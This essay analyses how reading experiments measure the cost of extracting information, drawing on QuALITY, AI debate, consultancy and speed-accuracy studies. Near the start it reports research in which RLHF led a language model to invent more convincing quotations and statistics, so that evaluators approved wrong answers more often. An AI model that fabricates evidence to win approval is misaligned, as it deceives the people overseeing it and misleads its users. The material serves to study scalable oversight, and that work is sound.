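| Evaluators' errors, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Evaluators' errors, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Wrong answers approved, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Wrong answers approved, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |

RLHF hardly changed the model's accuracy, but evaluators approved of its answers more often. With the task-specific reward model, they did worse than chance, even though the whole story was on the screen. A few gullible people are unlikely to have produced this result, since the error rate rose for 76% of the evaluators with the general reward model and for 71% with the task-specific one. The evaluators had not stopped trying either, since on average they used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF.

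Wen and colleagues read the arguments and found that both versions of the model made up evidence. After RLHF, though, the invented quotations and statistics were more convincing, and the arguments contradicted themselves less often. Before RLHF, evaluators could often reject a wrong answer because the argument for it was nonsense, but now they had to go back to the story, and three minutes gave them little time to do so.

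Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute what caused the change. They went through the code and found that during training the model was given only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough to settle the question, and for about 86–88% of the examples it judged that they did not. The reward models were not given the story. They scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so they could not reward an answer for being correct. A model trained this way can do little except guess and argue well.

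Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. With the original set-up, the reward again rose while accuracy fell somewhat. When they gave both models the full story, switched to a newer version of Llama and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the shortened stories with the newer model and the new prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore seems to explain why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but it isn't enough by itself to reproduce everything Wen and colleagues saw.

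According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because realistic human evaluation also involves truncation and limited information. The first author added that judges in an earlier debate experiment hadn't had the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions none of this, and that those judges had other information to rely on. A reward model without the story is a fair imitation of some human feedback, since hurried reviewers may never look at the source. But that doesn't explain why the model that wrote the answers was also given only a tenth of the story.

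The critique seriously weakens this experiment's support for the claim that ordinary training on human approval makes models misleading. It doesn't change the human measurements, because Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the part with evaluators and so have no new timings or error rates to compare with the old ones. They argue that a model would probably have to learn to fool the reward model before it could fool people, so a properly trained model might not have raised the evaluators' errors at all, but nobody has tested this with people.

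For measuring how hard it is to extract information, the effect on human readers matters more than its cause. Evaluators had the same questions, the same stories and the same three minutes, and they made more mistakes when the accompanying argument was more persuasive. Resisting a wrong answer took more work, which adds to the time a reader needs. A timed score therefore measures the combined effect of the text and everything else on the reader's screen.

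### From a difference in scores to a difference in cost

A comparison under one time limit can rank extraction costs, but only at some levels of reliability. Write L for the time limit, A₀ for accuracy without help and A₁ for accuracy with it, and treat a whole set of questions as one task. Suppose that extra time never makes readers worse. Then for any level p that satisfies

A₀(L) < p ≤ A₁(L)

readers without help need longer than L to reach p, and readers with help need at most L. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, L is five minutes and p can be anything from about 49% to 76.8%. Reaching 60% accuracy took the four participants more than five minutes alone and at most five minutes with the model. Neither group reached 90%, so for that level the experiment gives no ranking.

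The range is much narrower for the snippets in the first debate experiment. On the questions with scores of 68.0% and 73.3%, snippets lowered the time needed to reach 70% accuracy from more than 90 seconds to 90 seconds or less. They may well have lowered the time needed to reach 75% too, but someone would have to run the experiment with a longer limit to find out.

Results at one time limit may not hold at another, because the same help can raise accuracy under a short limit and lower it under a long one. For example, a lease summary that is wrong only about roof repairs might help tenants who have one minute, but hurt tenants who have 20 minutes if it persuades them to stop reading before they reach the repairs clause.

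We also can't tell from a difference in accuracy alone how much time the help saves. For a small improvement, the time saved is roughly the improvement divided by the number of points that unaided readers gain per extra minute. Snippets, for example, added 5 points at 90 seconds. If judges with only the story gain 10 points per extra minute, the snippets save about 30 seconds. If they gain only 1 point per minute, the snippets save about five minutes for the same 5 points.

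Comparisons between experiments are harder still, because the researchers chose their readers in different ways. For the two-turn debate, Parrish and colleagues kept the most accurate half of their pilot judges. Bowman and colleagues removed their most accurate reader, and Wen and colleagues removed their least accurate ones. Each choice is defensible for its purpose, but each changes the unaided score. This probably helps explain why Bowman's participants got only 48.6% right in five minutes, close to the 48.2% that workers in QuALITY's speed validation got in 45 seconds. Both groups chose among four options, but they answered different samples of questions and were recruited very differently, so the two figures are weak evidence that the extra four minutes made no difference.

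Within one experiment, the limit also has to suit the readers. If it is so short that everyone guesses, or so long that nearly everyone finds the answer, even good help will hardly change the score. The reader who scored 89% alone could have gained at most 11 points from the model, however much time it saved. A comparison that finds no difference may mean that the help doesn't make information easier to extract, or that it does so for people who would have found the answer anyway. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to record how long each reader took to reach the answer, or try more than one limit.

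## The case for charging readers for evidence instead of capping their time

An experimenter can also let people take as long as they like but charge them for each new piece of evidence. People who want the best result will stop when they expect the next piece to be worth less than its price, so the amount they buy shows what they were willing to pay for the answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment of this kind with QuALITY's stories.

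Michael and colleagues wanted to test AI debate, not to measure texts. In the timed debate studies, judges could skim the story, and Michael and colleagues suspected that the judges learned so much from skimming that they paid little attention to the debaters. So they hid the story completely. Their judges saw only the debaters' arguments and the snippets the debaters chose to quote, and had no time limit.

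### How a judge buys a round

The researchers hired 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, who took turns as debaters and judges. The questions came from the HARD subset, and untimed readers had rated each one as needing more than a sentence or two of context. Two debaters read the story, and one defended the correct option while the other defended the most tempting distractor.

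The judge began by stating a probability for each option. Each debater then wrote up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be snippets. The average story had 27,700 characters, so a round could reveal at most 1.8% of it. After each round, the judge could ask questions, gave new probabilities, and either ended the debate or paid for another round. The judge's score was:

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

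Here p is the probability that the judge gave to the correct option at the end, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Before the deduction for rounds, a judge who is certain and right scores 0, one who says 50% scores −1, and one who gives the correct option only 1% scores about −6.6. Judges get the best average score by stating what they believe. Scores are measured in bits, where one bit is the amount of information that takes someone from 50% to certainty, and each round subtracts a twentieth of a bit. Without this deduction, a judge could continue until the debaters had quoted the whole story.

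Suppose a judge is 70% sure of an option. Stopping now gives an average score of 0.7 × log₂(0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3), or −0.88. If the judge plans to take one more round and then stop, and expects it to move the 70% to either 90% or 50% with equal chances, the average score is −0.73 before the 0.05 charge for the round and −0.78 after it, so the round is worth taking. If the judge expects to move only to 80% or 60%, the average is −0.85 before the charge and −0.90 after it, so it is better to stop.

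Michael and colleagues chose the price with a simpler calculation. They reasoned that for a judge who is 90% confident, another round is worth its price even if it raises their confidence by only 2 points, so judges would have good reason to continue until they were very sure. But a judge who knew that the next round would raise their confidence should already be more confident. The judge can reasonably expect only that their confidence will move up or down, and from 90% it has to move about 7 or 8 points in either direction to justify the price. The price is therefore higher than the calculation suggests, and a sensible judge might often stop at 90%.

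### What a chosen cost adds

With a time limit, the experimenter learns only whether each person finished in time. In QuALITY's speed validation, a worker who needed 50 seconds gets the same mark as one who needed an hour. When judges are charged for each round, the experimenter can distinguish a judge who needs one round from one who needs five, even if both answer correctly.

The stated probabilities also show partial progress. In an example debate that Michael and colleagues published, the judge had to decide why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct option was that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong option was that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. The judge's belief in the correct option fell from 50% to 30% after the opening statements, then rose to 60% after the second round and 99% after the third. Before the penalty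 for rounds, stopping at 30% would have scored −1.74, while stopping at 99% scored −0.01. The two extra rounds added only 0.10 to the penalty. An experimenter who had stopped the judge after the opening statements would have seen only a wrong answer.

However, the stopping point shows only that the judge expected the next round to be worth less than 0.05 bits. It doesn't give the extraction cost as defined by T_p, because judges can stop at any level of confidence. At a price of 0.01 bits, the same judge would probably have continued longer. Like a single time limit, a single price gives only one point on a curve, so an experimenter would have to try several prices to see how accuracy rises with spending.

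Sorting the debates by length would also not give a valid accuracy-time curve, because judges are likely to stop early on easy questions and continue on hard ones. Long debates could then have lower accuracy than short ones, even if every extra round helped.

### Results, and which cost to count

Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. They assigned the adviser the correct option half the time and the distractor the other half, and doubled the length limits so that a round could contain as much text as a debate round. They also ran both formats with OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and advisers, but always used human judges.

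| | Correct | Rounds | New quotation per round | Information per round | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 2.7 | 362 characters | 0.09 bits | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 74% | 4.0 | 402 characters | 0.01 bits | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 78% | 3.8 | 127 characters | 0.00 bits | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 80% | 4.2 | 169 characters | 0.01 bits | −1.16 |

Judges were more accurate in human debates than in human consultancies, although the difference was only just statistically significant. They also needed less evidence. By the end, debaters had revealed 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% for advisers.

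In the other three conditions, judges would have scored better by giving 50% odds at the start, which scores −1. The penalty for each round, which Michael and colleagues blame, explains only part of this. It took off at most 0.21 points over about four rounds, and without it the three averages would still lie between −0.95 and −1.04. These judges were right about three-quarters of the time, so they should have scored much better. For example, a judge who is right 80% of the time and always says 80% averages −0.72 before the penalty.

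The missing points must come from confidence in wrong answers. A judge who is 99% sure of the wrong option loses as many points as they would for using about 130 rounds. The score is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence judges needed, because a few confident mistakes can outweigh all the deductions for rounds. The number of rounds and the amount of text revealed are better measures.

Debates took 32% fewer rounds than consultancies and revealed about 40% less of the story, but these two measures leave out much of what the judge had to read. Debaters wrote more per round than advisers did, 1,319 characters against 1,004. Multiplying by the number of rounds gives roughly 3,600 characters for a debate and 4,000 for a consultancy, so debates were only about 11% shorter.

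The 3.5% also makes judging sound easier than it was. A whole session, including the judge's own comments, ran to about 1,000 words, which takes about four minutes to read. That is close to the five minutes judges had in the two-turn debate experiment, where they could also search the story.

### When judges stop too soon

The amount of evidence judges request is informative only if they choose well when to stop. Michael and colleagues examined the human debates in which the judge got the answer wrong. In 25% of them, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could rebut the other. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and ended the debate immediately. There were only about two dozen wrong judgments, so the 25% is about six debates. Stopping after one round may also be a good strategy overall, if it usually avoids the charge for another round and only sometimes leads to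 a mistake.

Michael and colleagues suspect that judges were also avoiding the time and effort of judging another round, which the formula leaves out. They paid judges by the hour whatever their scores, and relied on a leaderboard to motivate them. A judge who continued would have lost no money, and may even have earned more. The deterrents to another round were therefore the loss of a twentieth of a point on a leaderboard and the tedium of judging, and nobody knows how strong the second was. If it varied between judges, some of the differences in how many rounds they chose reflect patience.

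Overconfidence would have the same effect. In human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure of their answer were right 88% of the time. Judges who believe they have almost nothing left to learn won't pay for more evidence. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round after the opening statements and after any change of sides, or rewarding correct answers more. A compulsory round might well prevent some errors, but the judge would no longer choose whether to buy it.

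### The cost of questioning someone who has read the text

A more serious objection is that these judges never search the text. The debaters read the whole story and look for the evidence, and their time doesn't count towards the judge's score. Similarly, a tenant might ask both the landlord's agent and a tenants' adviser who pays for a leaking roof. If the answer is clear after two exchanges, the tenant has learned that these two people are easy to question, but the lease might still take an hour to search.

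The results also depended heavily on who was debating or advising. GPT-4 was much worse than people at supplying evidence. In AI debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates, and judges used about one more round on average. Human advisers who defended the wrong option deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the wrong judgments in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. All the stories came from the same collection, so these differences reflect the debaters and advisers more than the texts.

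Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, study the ideal case mathematically. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect, in the input and the transcript together, to decide a yes-or-no question correctly. In one of their methods, a debater writes out every step of a calculation, and the opponent points to a step that is wrong. The judge checks only that step. If the full calculation takes s elementary logical steps, the judge needs at most

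log₂(s) + 3

bits. The logarithm is the cost of reading which step the opponent disputes, and the other three bits are that step's claimed result and its two inputs. For a million steps, the judge needs about 23 bits. For two million steps, the judge needs about 24.

With debaters this good, doubling the calculation adds one bit to the judge's work, whereas someone searching a document twice as long may have to read twice as much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited abilities and a judge who never makes a mistake, so their formula can't predict how many rounds a real judge will buy. But it shows that the work of questioning experts can stay almost flat while the work of finding the answer oneself rises steeply. A judge's needing little questioning is therefore weak evidence that a text is easy to search.

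Still, the text itself probably affects how much evidence judges ask for. If one sentence settles a question, a debater can quote it in the opening statement. If the answer depends on five scenes, the judge may need several rounds to see how they fit together. The amount of text revealed is a rough measure of how much a reader needs once someone else has found the relevant passages, which QuALITY's context ratings were also meant to capture. Unlike those ratings, it is based on what judges actually asked for. But it also depends on how well the debaters choose their quotations. In 46% of the wrong judgments in human debates, the debater defending the correct option had not used the available evidence well.

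### Later experiments without a clock or a price

Most later researchers kept the story hidden but stopped charging judges for evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the charge with a fixed amount of reading. Every debate and consultancy had three rounds and at most 900 words in total. They chose three rounds partly to stop judges from ending too early, as some of Michael's judges had. Human judges were right 88% of the time after AI debates and 78% after AI consultancies. Letting judges ask questions during a debate did not make them more accurate. But a fixed length gives judges as much to read for an easy question as for a hard one, so accuracy is again the only result that can vary.

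Khan and colleagues also varied the number of rounds from one to six, with language models as judges. More rounds did not make the judges more accurate, and a weaker model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became much less accurate after the second round. Comparisons of extraction difficulty usually assume that extra time never makes a reader less accurate. That may be reasonable for someone reading a lease, but it is less safe when half the extra material comes from a debater trying to mislead the judge.

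In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used models in place of human judges. On reading tasks, they hid the article from the judges and fixed the number of debate rounds. Judges did better with a debate than with only the question and the options, but worse than when they could read the article. On tasks with no hidden text, such as mathematics and logic, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering directly. Much of the benefit in the reading experiments therefore seems to come from giving judges back some of the hidden information. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) also hid HARD stories from a model judge and fixed the number of rounds, to compare ways of improving debaters.

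Kenton and colleagues described judges who see only short quotations as "artificially" limited. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind repeated the remark a year later in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Hiding the text has the advantage of leaving judges' ability to reason intact. But Shah and colleagues expect future AI systems to surpass people in reasoning and persuasion too, and hiding a story from judges can't simulate that gap. Their objection concerns how well the experiments represent AI oversight. The limit is also artificial as a way to measure how hard information is to extract, because a person with a lease or an annual report can usually open it.

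Two studies from October 2026 tested human judges without a time limit on reading a source. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gave people no source text. The study recruited 507 people without expertise in the topics, which included supersonic aircraft and mirror life, and relied on their lack of knowledge to make them weak judges. Each AI debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Participants answered before and after the debate, so their first answers served as the comparison. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. Part of the difference may come from the debate group's lower start, since the final scores were only 9 points apart. Because participants had no text to search, the result is evidence about how people revise their beliefs and has little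 bearing on how hard it is to extract information from a text.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 participants judge AI debates about detective stories they had not read. Instead of capping reading time, the researchers made participants keep each of a debate's six turns open for a minimum time before moving on. They also excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute, and paid a 50-cent bonus for identifying the culprit.

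In most of the debates, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, for instance by adding jargon or making them longer. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. Ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect, because they kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six language models.

Persuasive arguments misled people in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, and the three-minute deadline may have been the reason. But persuasive writing also swayed Liu's participants, whose rules slowed them down, although they had no story to check.

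## How much the score depends on the time allowed

Pang and colleagues gave their workers 45 seconds, but they could have chosen 30 seconds or two minutes. More time would probably have raised the scores. That would hardly matter for comparing texts unless it also changed their order, in which case a ranking at 45 seconds would hold only for readers who have about that long.

### How accuracy grows with time

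Psychologists have studied the trade-off between speed and accuracy for more than a century, mostly in tasks that take a second or two. They often describe it with an equation that Wayne Wickelgren set out in 1977. For the share of correct answers, it is:

A(t) = c + (λ − c)(1 − e^(−β(t−δ))) for t > δ

Here c is the accuracy of a blind guess, which is 25% with four options. Accuracy stays at c during the delay, δ, which is the time a reader needs before learning anything useful. It then climbs towards a ceiling, λ, at a rate, β, and the remaining distance halves every 0.69/β seconds. *Bayesian adaptive method for estimating speed–accuracy tradeoff functions of multiple task conditions* (Baek and Park, 2023) uses an equivalent form for tasks with two options, where a blind guess is 50% accurate.

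In an invented example, text A is a long but orderly report. Nearly all readers eventually find the answer, but it takes them a while. Text B is a short, muddled memo. Readers reach the right paragraph quickly, but many misunderstand it. Each text has one four-option question and a delay of 15 seconds.

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling (λ) | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Rate per second (β) | 0.005 | 0.03 |
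| Accuracy at 45 seconds | 35% | 46% |
| Accuracy at 2.5 minutes | 59% | 59% |
| Accuracy at 5 minutes | 78% | 60% |

For text A at 45 seconds, the calculation is 0.25 + 0.70 × (1 − e^(−0.15)), or about 0.35. Text B looks easier at limits under two and a half minutes, and text A looks easier at longer ones. Ranking the texts by the time needed for a given share of readers to answer produces a similar reversal. Half of the readers can answer after 57 seconds with text B and 103 seconds with text A. With text A, 80% can answer after about five and a half minutes, but with text B the share never reaches 80%.

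We couldn't have predicted this from the scores at 45 seconds. Text B's 46% would also fit a text with a ceiling of 95% and a rate of about 0.012, and that text would score 93% at five minutes. *The structure-sensitivity of memory access*, a study of how people understand Chinese sentences, also makes the point that a single pair of time and accuracy can conflate how likely people are to succeed with how fast they do it.

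Reversals aren't inevitable, though. If two texts differ only in their ceiling, or only in their rate or delay, their curves never cross. They can cross only if one text has the advantage in one of these and the other text has it in another, as in the example. *Poor readers' retrieval mechanism* reports measured curves for three kinds of sentence, each with more words between the subject and its verb than the last. The ceilings differed greatly, but the best-fitting model had the same rate for all three. With curves like these, the order would be the same at almost any time limit. But these readers were judging single sentences within seconds, which is very different from searching a story.

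In QuALITY, EASY questions have higher scores than HARD ones at 45 seconds by definition, and they still do when readers have unlimited time (97.0% against 89.1%). This is only a rough check of whether the time limit affects which questions are harder, because the scores are averages, and many individual questions could swap places without changing them.

### A pilot with three limits

Parrish and colleagues varied the time limit while piloting their single-turn debate experiment. Judges had 60 seconds in the first round. Several who saw arguments complained that they couldn't read them in time, so the researchers allowed 90 seconds on half of the questions in the second round. In the third round they allowed 120 seconds on half and 90 on the rest. Accuracy rose very slightly from 60 to 90 seconds, and judges tended to do slightly worse at 120 seconds than at 90. Parrish and colleagues concluded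 that limits in this range make virtually no difference.

The longer limits came later, when the judges had more practice, which complicates the comparison. In QuALITY's speed validation, where the limit was always 45 seconds, average accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last. Pang and colleagues think that workers had found better ways to search. If the pilot judges also improved, they had both more time and more skill in the later rounds, and their scores still hardly rose. But the writers were learning too. They could see how often their arguments had fooled a judge, so their later arguments may have been more misleading.

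The pilot also showed that judges who had only the story gained the most from extra time. Their condition is the closest to a plain timed reading test, so the pilot is weakest as evidence about how hard information is to extract. Parrish and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether judges were failing to benefit from the arguments because they had no time to read them, and the small gain in the other conditions was reassuring on that question.

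Many judges didn't use all their time. In the main experiment, where the limit was 90 seconds, the median judge with only the story submitted an answer after 69 seconds. The medians were 54 seconds with snippets and 57 with snippets and arguments. A judge who stops after 54 seconds would benefit from a 120-second limit only if it led them to keep looking. The pilot therefore shows the effect of allowing judges more time, whereas the speed-accuracy function describes the effect of spending more time.

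Like crowdworkers, candidates in veterinary exams stopped early. *Identification of parameters for electronic distance examinations* reports that they used an average of 47 to 57 of the 90 seconds allowed per question. But they had no text to search, so they had less reason to use all the time.

Parrish and colleagues also found no correlation between judges' average time and their average accuracy. This compares different people, so it doesn't show whether extra time helps a given judge. Suppose a fast judge reaches 70% accuracy in 40 seconds and a slow one reaches it in 80, and each stops there. Their scores are the same, even though both would have done worse with less time. *Fast and slow errors* describes a similar result for quick decisions. In a common model of such decisions, people who are told to hurry become less accurate, yet under any one instruction their fast answers are as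 accurate as their slow ones.

### From 45 seconds to five minutes

QuALITY's speed validators scored 48.2% with 45 seconds and Bowman's unaided readers scored 48.6% with five minutes, but the two groups weren't comparable. The 48.2% is an average over six rounds in which the workers improved by 19 points, so the apparent effect of the extra time ranges from a gain of about 9 points, compared with the first round, to a loss of 10, compared with the last. The five-minute score comes from four people answering the same 100 questions, and the choice of questions alone could move it by up to 10 points either way. It also leaves out a fifth reader, who scored 89%.

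The incentives differed too. Pang and colleagues paid 20 cents for each correct answer on top of the task fee. Bowman and colleagues paid by the hour, with no reward for accuracy, although they thought all their participants made a serious effort. The bonus may have made the 45-second workers search harder. Any of these differences could hide a real benefit from the extra time, so the two scores can't give even a rough estimate of how much the score changes between 45 seconds and five minutes.

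### How much people can read in the time

Reading speed gives an idea of how much text people can read in the time allowed. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. On average, adults silently read English fiction at 260 words a minute and non-fiction at 238, which is slower than the commonly quoted 300. For fiction, most adults fall between 200 and 320. Scanning a page for particular words is faster, and Brysbaert cites reading researcher Ronald Carver's estimate of 650 words a minute.

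Without punctuation marks, the average QuALITY text has roughly 4,000 words. At 260 words a minute that takes about 15 minutes, the low end of the 15 to 30 minutes that Bowman and colleagues estimate for reading a story in full. Within the various limits, a person could cover these shares of it:

| Time with the text | Reading at 260 words a minute | Scanning at 650 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
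| 40 seconds | 4% | 11% |
| 60 seconds | 7% | 16% |
| 90 seconds | 10% | 24% |
| 2 minutes | 13% | 33% |
| 5 minutes | 33% | 81% |

The very small gain in the pilot from 60 to 120 seconds doesn't show that accuracy stays flat as the time allowed increases. Suppose one sentence, which could be anywhere in the story, settles the question, and a reader starts at the top, reads at normal speed and guesses if the time runs out. With two options, this reader's accuracy would climb steadily to the ceiling as the time increased, but the extra minute would add only about 3 points, which would fit the pilot result.

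With four options, the same imaginary reader would score 28% in speed validation and 49% after five minutes. The real workers scored 48.2% in speed validation, so they were clearly using a better method than reading from the top, such as searching for keywords or ruling out unlikely options. Bowman's four readers did no better in five minutes than the imaginary reader would.

This suggests that accuracy might rise quickly while keyword searches turn up the easy-to-find answers, then stay almost level until the reader has covered a good part of the story. It has to climb again eventually, because individual readers without a time limit agreed with the final answer 91.2% of the time. The standard function can't produce this shape, since it has a single rate and is steepest at the start. A researcher who fitted it to limits between 30 seconds and two minutes might mistake the plateau for the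 ceiling and conclude that half of the questions are impossible to answer.

Parrish and colleagues considered another explanation, that 120 seconds is still so short that judges rushed as much as they did with 60. They doubted this because they would have expected the effect to vary more from judge to judge. The unused time also counts against it, although a visible countdown can make people hurry even if they finish early. According to the review *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, time pressure may encourage people taking intelligence tests to guess or ignore part of the information, and may lower their motivation, though many of these effects are speculative. If they occur in reading tests, someone with a 45-second limit works differently from the start than they would with five minutes.

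A third possibility is that people give up before the time limit. This explanation fits the completion times best and is compatible with a plateau. After a few dozen questions, a judge may have learned that if the first two searches fail, another half-minute rarely helps. An experimenter could test whether judges stop too soon by making some of them keep the text open until the limit and checking whether their accuracy rises.

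If Bowman's excluded reader didn't cheat, it is more likely that they knew which parts to read than that they were a talented speed-reader. Reading 4,000 words in five minutes means reading 800 words a minute, two and a half times the top of the normal range for fiction. Brysbaert cites a review which argues that people can't exceed 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

### Reading once and answering many questions

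Pang and colleagues estimate that each untimed reader in QuALITY spent 50 to 60 minutes on an article and its 20 questions, or a little under three minutes per question. These readers answered about 90% of the questions correctly. Bowman's four unaided readers were allowed more time, five minutes per question, but answered only about half correctly.

The difference is that the untimed readers read each article once and used it 20 times. If R is the time needed to read the text and q is the time to answer one question afterwards, the average time for each of n questions is:

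R/n + q

With 15 minutes for reading and 55 minutes in total, q is two minutes, including the time these readers spent rating each question. The average time per question, including reading, is 17 minutes for one question, five minutes for five and under three minutes for 20.

The time it takes to extract an answer depends on how many other answers the reader wants from the same text. Suppose a tenant can search a lease for any one answer in five minutes, or read the whole lease in 15 minutes and then answer each question in one. Searching is faster for up to three questions, and reading is faster from the fourth onwards. Speed validation uses a new article for every question, so it measures the time needed to answer a single question. That is the right measure for a tenant with one question about a leaking roof, but the time per answer is far too high for a lawyer who will be answering questions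 about the lease all year.

### When the time runs out

Experimenters also have to decide what to do when a reader hasn't answered in time. Pang and colleagues counted a blank as wrong, as did Parrish and colleagues. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the computer submitted whichever option the reader had selected at that moment.

Counting blanks as wrong makes a short limit look more harmful than it is. If 8% of people leave a four-option question blank, random guesses would have added about 2 percentage points to the score. With a very short limit, accuracy could fall below chance, which is the lowest value the speed-accuracy function can take. The effect was probably small in these experiments, because Pang and colleagues encouraged workers to guess and warned that they would lose access to the task if they left too many blanks, and Parrish and colleagues gave judges 30 seconds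 to choose after the text had disappeared.

A time limit can also raise the score if unfinished answers are filled in automatically. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked debt-collection cases in which the defendant had not responded. They had to decide whether each case, with a file averaging about 55 pages, satisfied seven legal requirements. Some had an AI assistant that quoted the relevant evidence. After ten minutes, the website marked every unfinished requirement as "satisfied".

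That was usually the correct answer, because only 89 of the 1,428 decisions in each group's 204 reviews involved a defect. A student who never opened a file would have been right about 94% of the time, while students working without the assistant averaged about 88%. But that student would have missed every defect, and defects are what a court most needs to find.

Few students are likely to have run out of time. Those without the assistant averaged about 49 seconds per requirement, or just under six minutes per case. But if they ran out of time more often than students with the assistant, the rule probably raised their score and made the assistant look less useful than it was. Worledge and colleagues also point out that real court attorneys average only four minutes per case, and that a tighter limit might have changed how much the assistant helped. Researchers could avoid most of these problems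 by reporting unfinished answers separately.

### Measuring more of the curve

Testing the same questions at several time limits is the most direct way to find out whether a ranking holds. Chance accuracy is usually known, but estimating the ceiling, rate and delay takes at least three limits. For reading, the limits should probably range from under a minute to 20 minutes or more, because limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds would miss a second, later rise in scores. The order of the limits should be random so that practice doesn't favor the longer ones.

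Measuring how the score changes with the time allowed takes a lot of data. According to Baek and Park, a conventional experiment uses six to eight time points with about 100 trials at each. They developed a method that picks each new time point based on what the earlier answers left uncertain. In a test of visual attention, it produced very similar curves with an eighth of the trials. But a participant in such a test can do hundreds of similar trials, whereas a reader who has answered a question about a story will remember the answer, so testing a single question at eight time limits with 100 answers each would take 800 people.

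Drawing a curve for each kind of text would take far fewer answers. Pang and colleagues collected five timed answers for each of 7,620 questions, or about 38,000 answers at one time limit. Dividing the same number among eight limits would give nearly 4,800 answers at each, enough to show whether Gutenberg stories are still harder than Slate articles when readers have ten minutes.

Readers who know the limit can still pace themselves or stop early. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* describes a common laboratory solution, in which participants wait for a tone and then have at most 300 milliseconds to respond. If the tone comes at unpredictable times, they can't plan for it. An experimenter could do something similar by taking a story away without warning and asking for an answer at once.

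Another option is to drop the limit and record how long each person takes to answer correctly. The time by which half of the readers have done so is a direct estimate of T_0.5, provided the total includes readers who never succeed. Averaging only the successful times would make the hardest questions seem quicker to answer than they are, because only the quickest readers would have solved them.

Self-paced readers also choose how careful to be. One person may answer when 60% sure and another may check everything twice. *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* raises this problem for ability tests. If researchers look only at accuracy, they measure each person's ability at whatever speed that person chose. The problem should shrink when people have generous time, because working even more slowly then hardly improves accuracy.

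Some statistical models use response times and accuracy together to separate difficulty from caution. *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) reviews one in which a person facing two options gathers noisy evidence until it favors one of them strongly enough. Answers are slower and less accurate when a harder question supplies poorer evidence, but slower and more accurate when a more cautious person requires more evidence. Because these patterns differ, a researcher can estimate difficulty and caution separately from the same answers.

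Researchers use related models in educational testing. *Modeling Response Time and Responses in Multidimensional Health Measurement* mentions studies that used response times to check whether a test's time limit was too tight, or to detect unusual behavior. Timed reading experiments could do the same with little extra work, because the computer already keeps time. The diffusion model would be harder to apply. It treats a decision as a steady build-up of one kind of evidence, but someone with 90 seconds and a long story may search for a keyword, skim three paragraphs, go back to the options and start again.

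## What readers do when they cannot read everything

In 40 seconds, a person can read about 4% of a QuALITY story, so a timed score depends heavily on which 4% they pick. Two equally good readers can get different results because one types a better search term. If many low scores come from poor searching, anyone who learned to search well might find the answers quickly in the same text.

### Ways to find an answer in 45 seconds

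Workers in speed validation saw the question and the options first, so they could plan a search without using up any time. The instructions encouraged them to skim or search for keywords, and to guess if they were still unsure. The obvious plan is to search for a name or an unusual word from the question. Another is to look where the answer is likely to be, which is possible even when the question contains no such word. One question asks what has happened to Morgan Brockman by the end of the passage, so the last few paragraphs are a sensible place to start. A worker can also rule out implausible options before opening the article, then search only for words that would separate the remaining ones.

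Workers searched the text well when the question allowed it. Pang and colleagues mixed in catch questions, which are easy questions that check whether people are trying. Some asked who had spoken a particular line, which workers could find with a single search, and others had three clearly improbable options. Workers got 83.8% of the catch questions right, compared with 48.2% of the ordinary ones, so most of the failures on ordinary questions can't be due to workers not knowing how to search a page.

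### How one word changes the cost

One QuALITY question asks how many caves two characters, Garmon and Rolf, had gone through before their crash. The options are thirty, thirty seven, forty and forty seven. Suppose one version of the story says, "Thirty-seven caves lay behind them when they crashed," and another says, "They had come through 37 caverns before they hit the wall." These invented sentences are equally plain, but a search for "caves", "thirty" or "crash" would find only the first.

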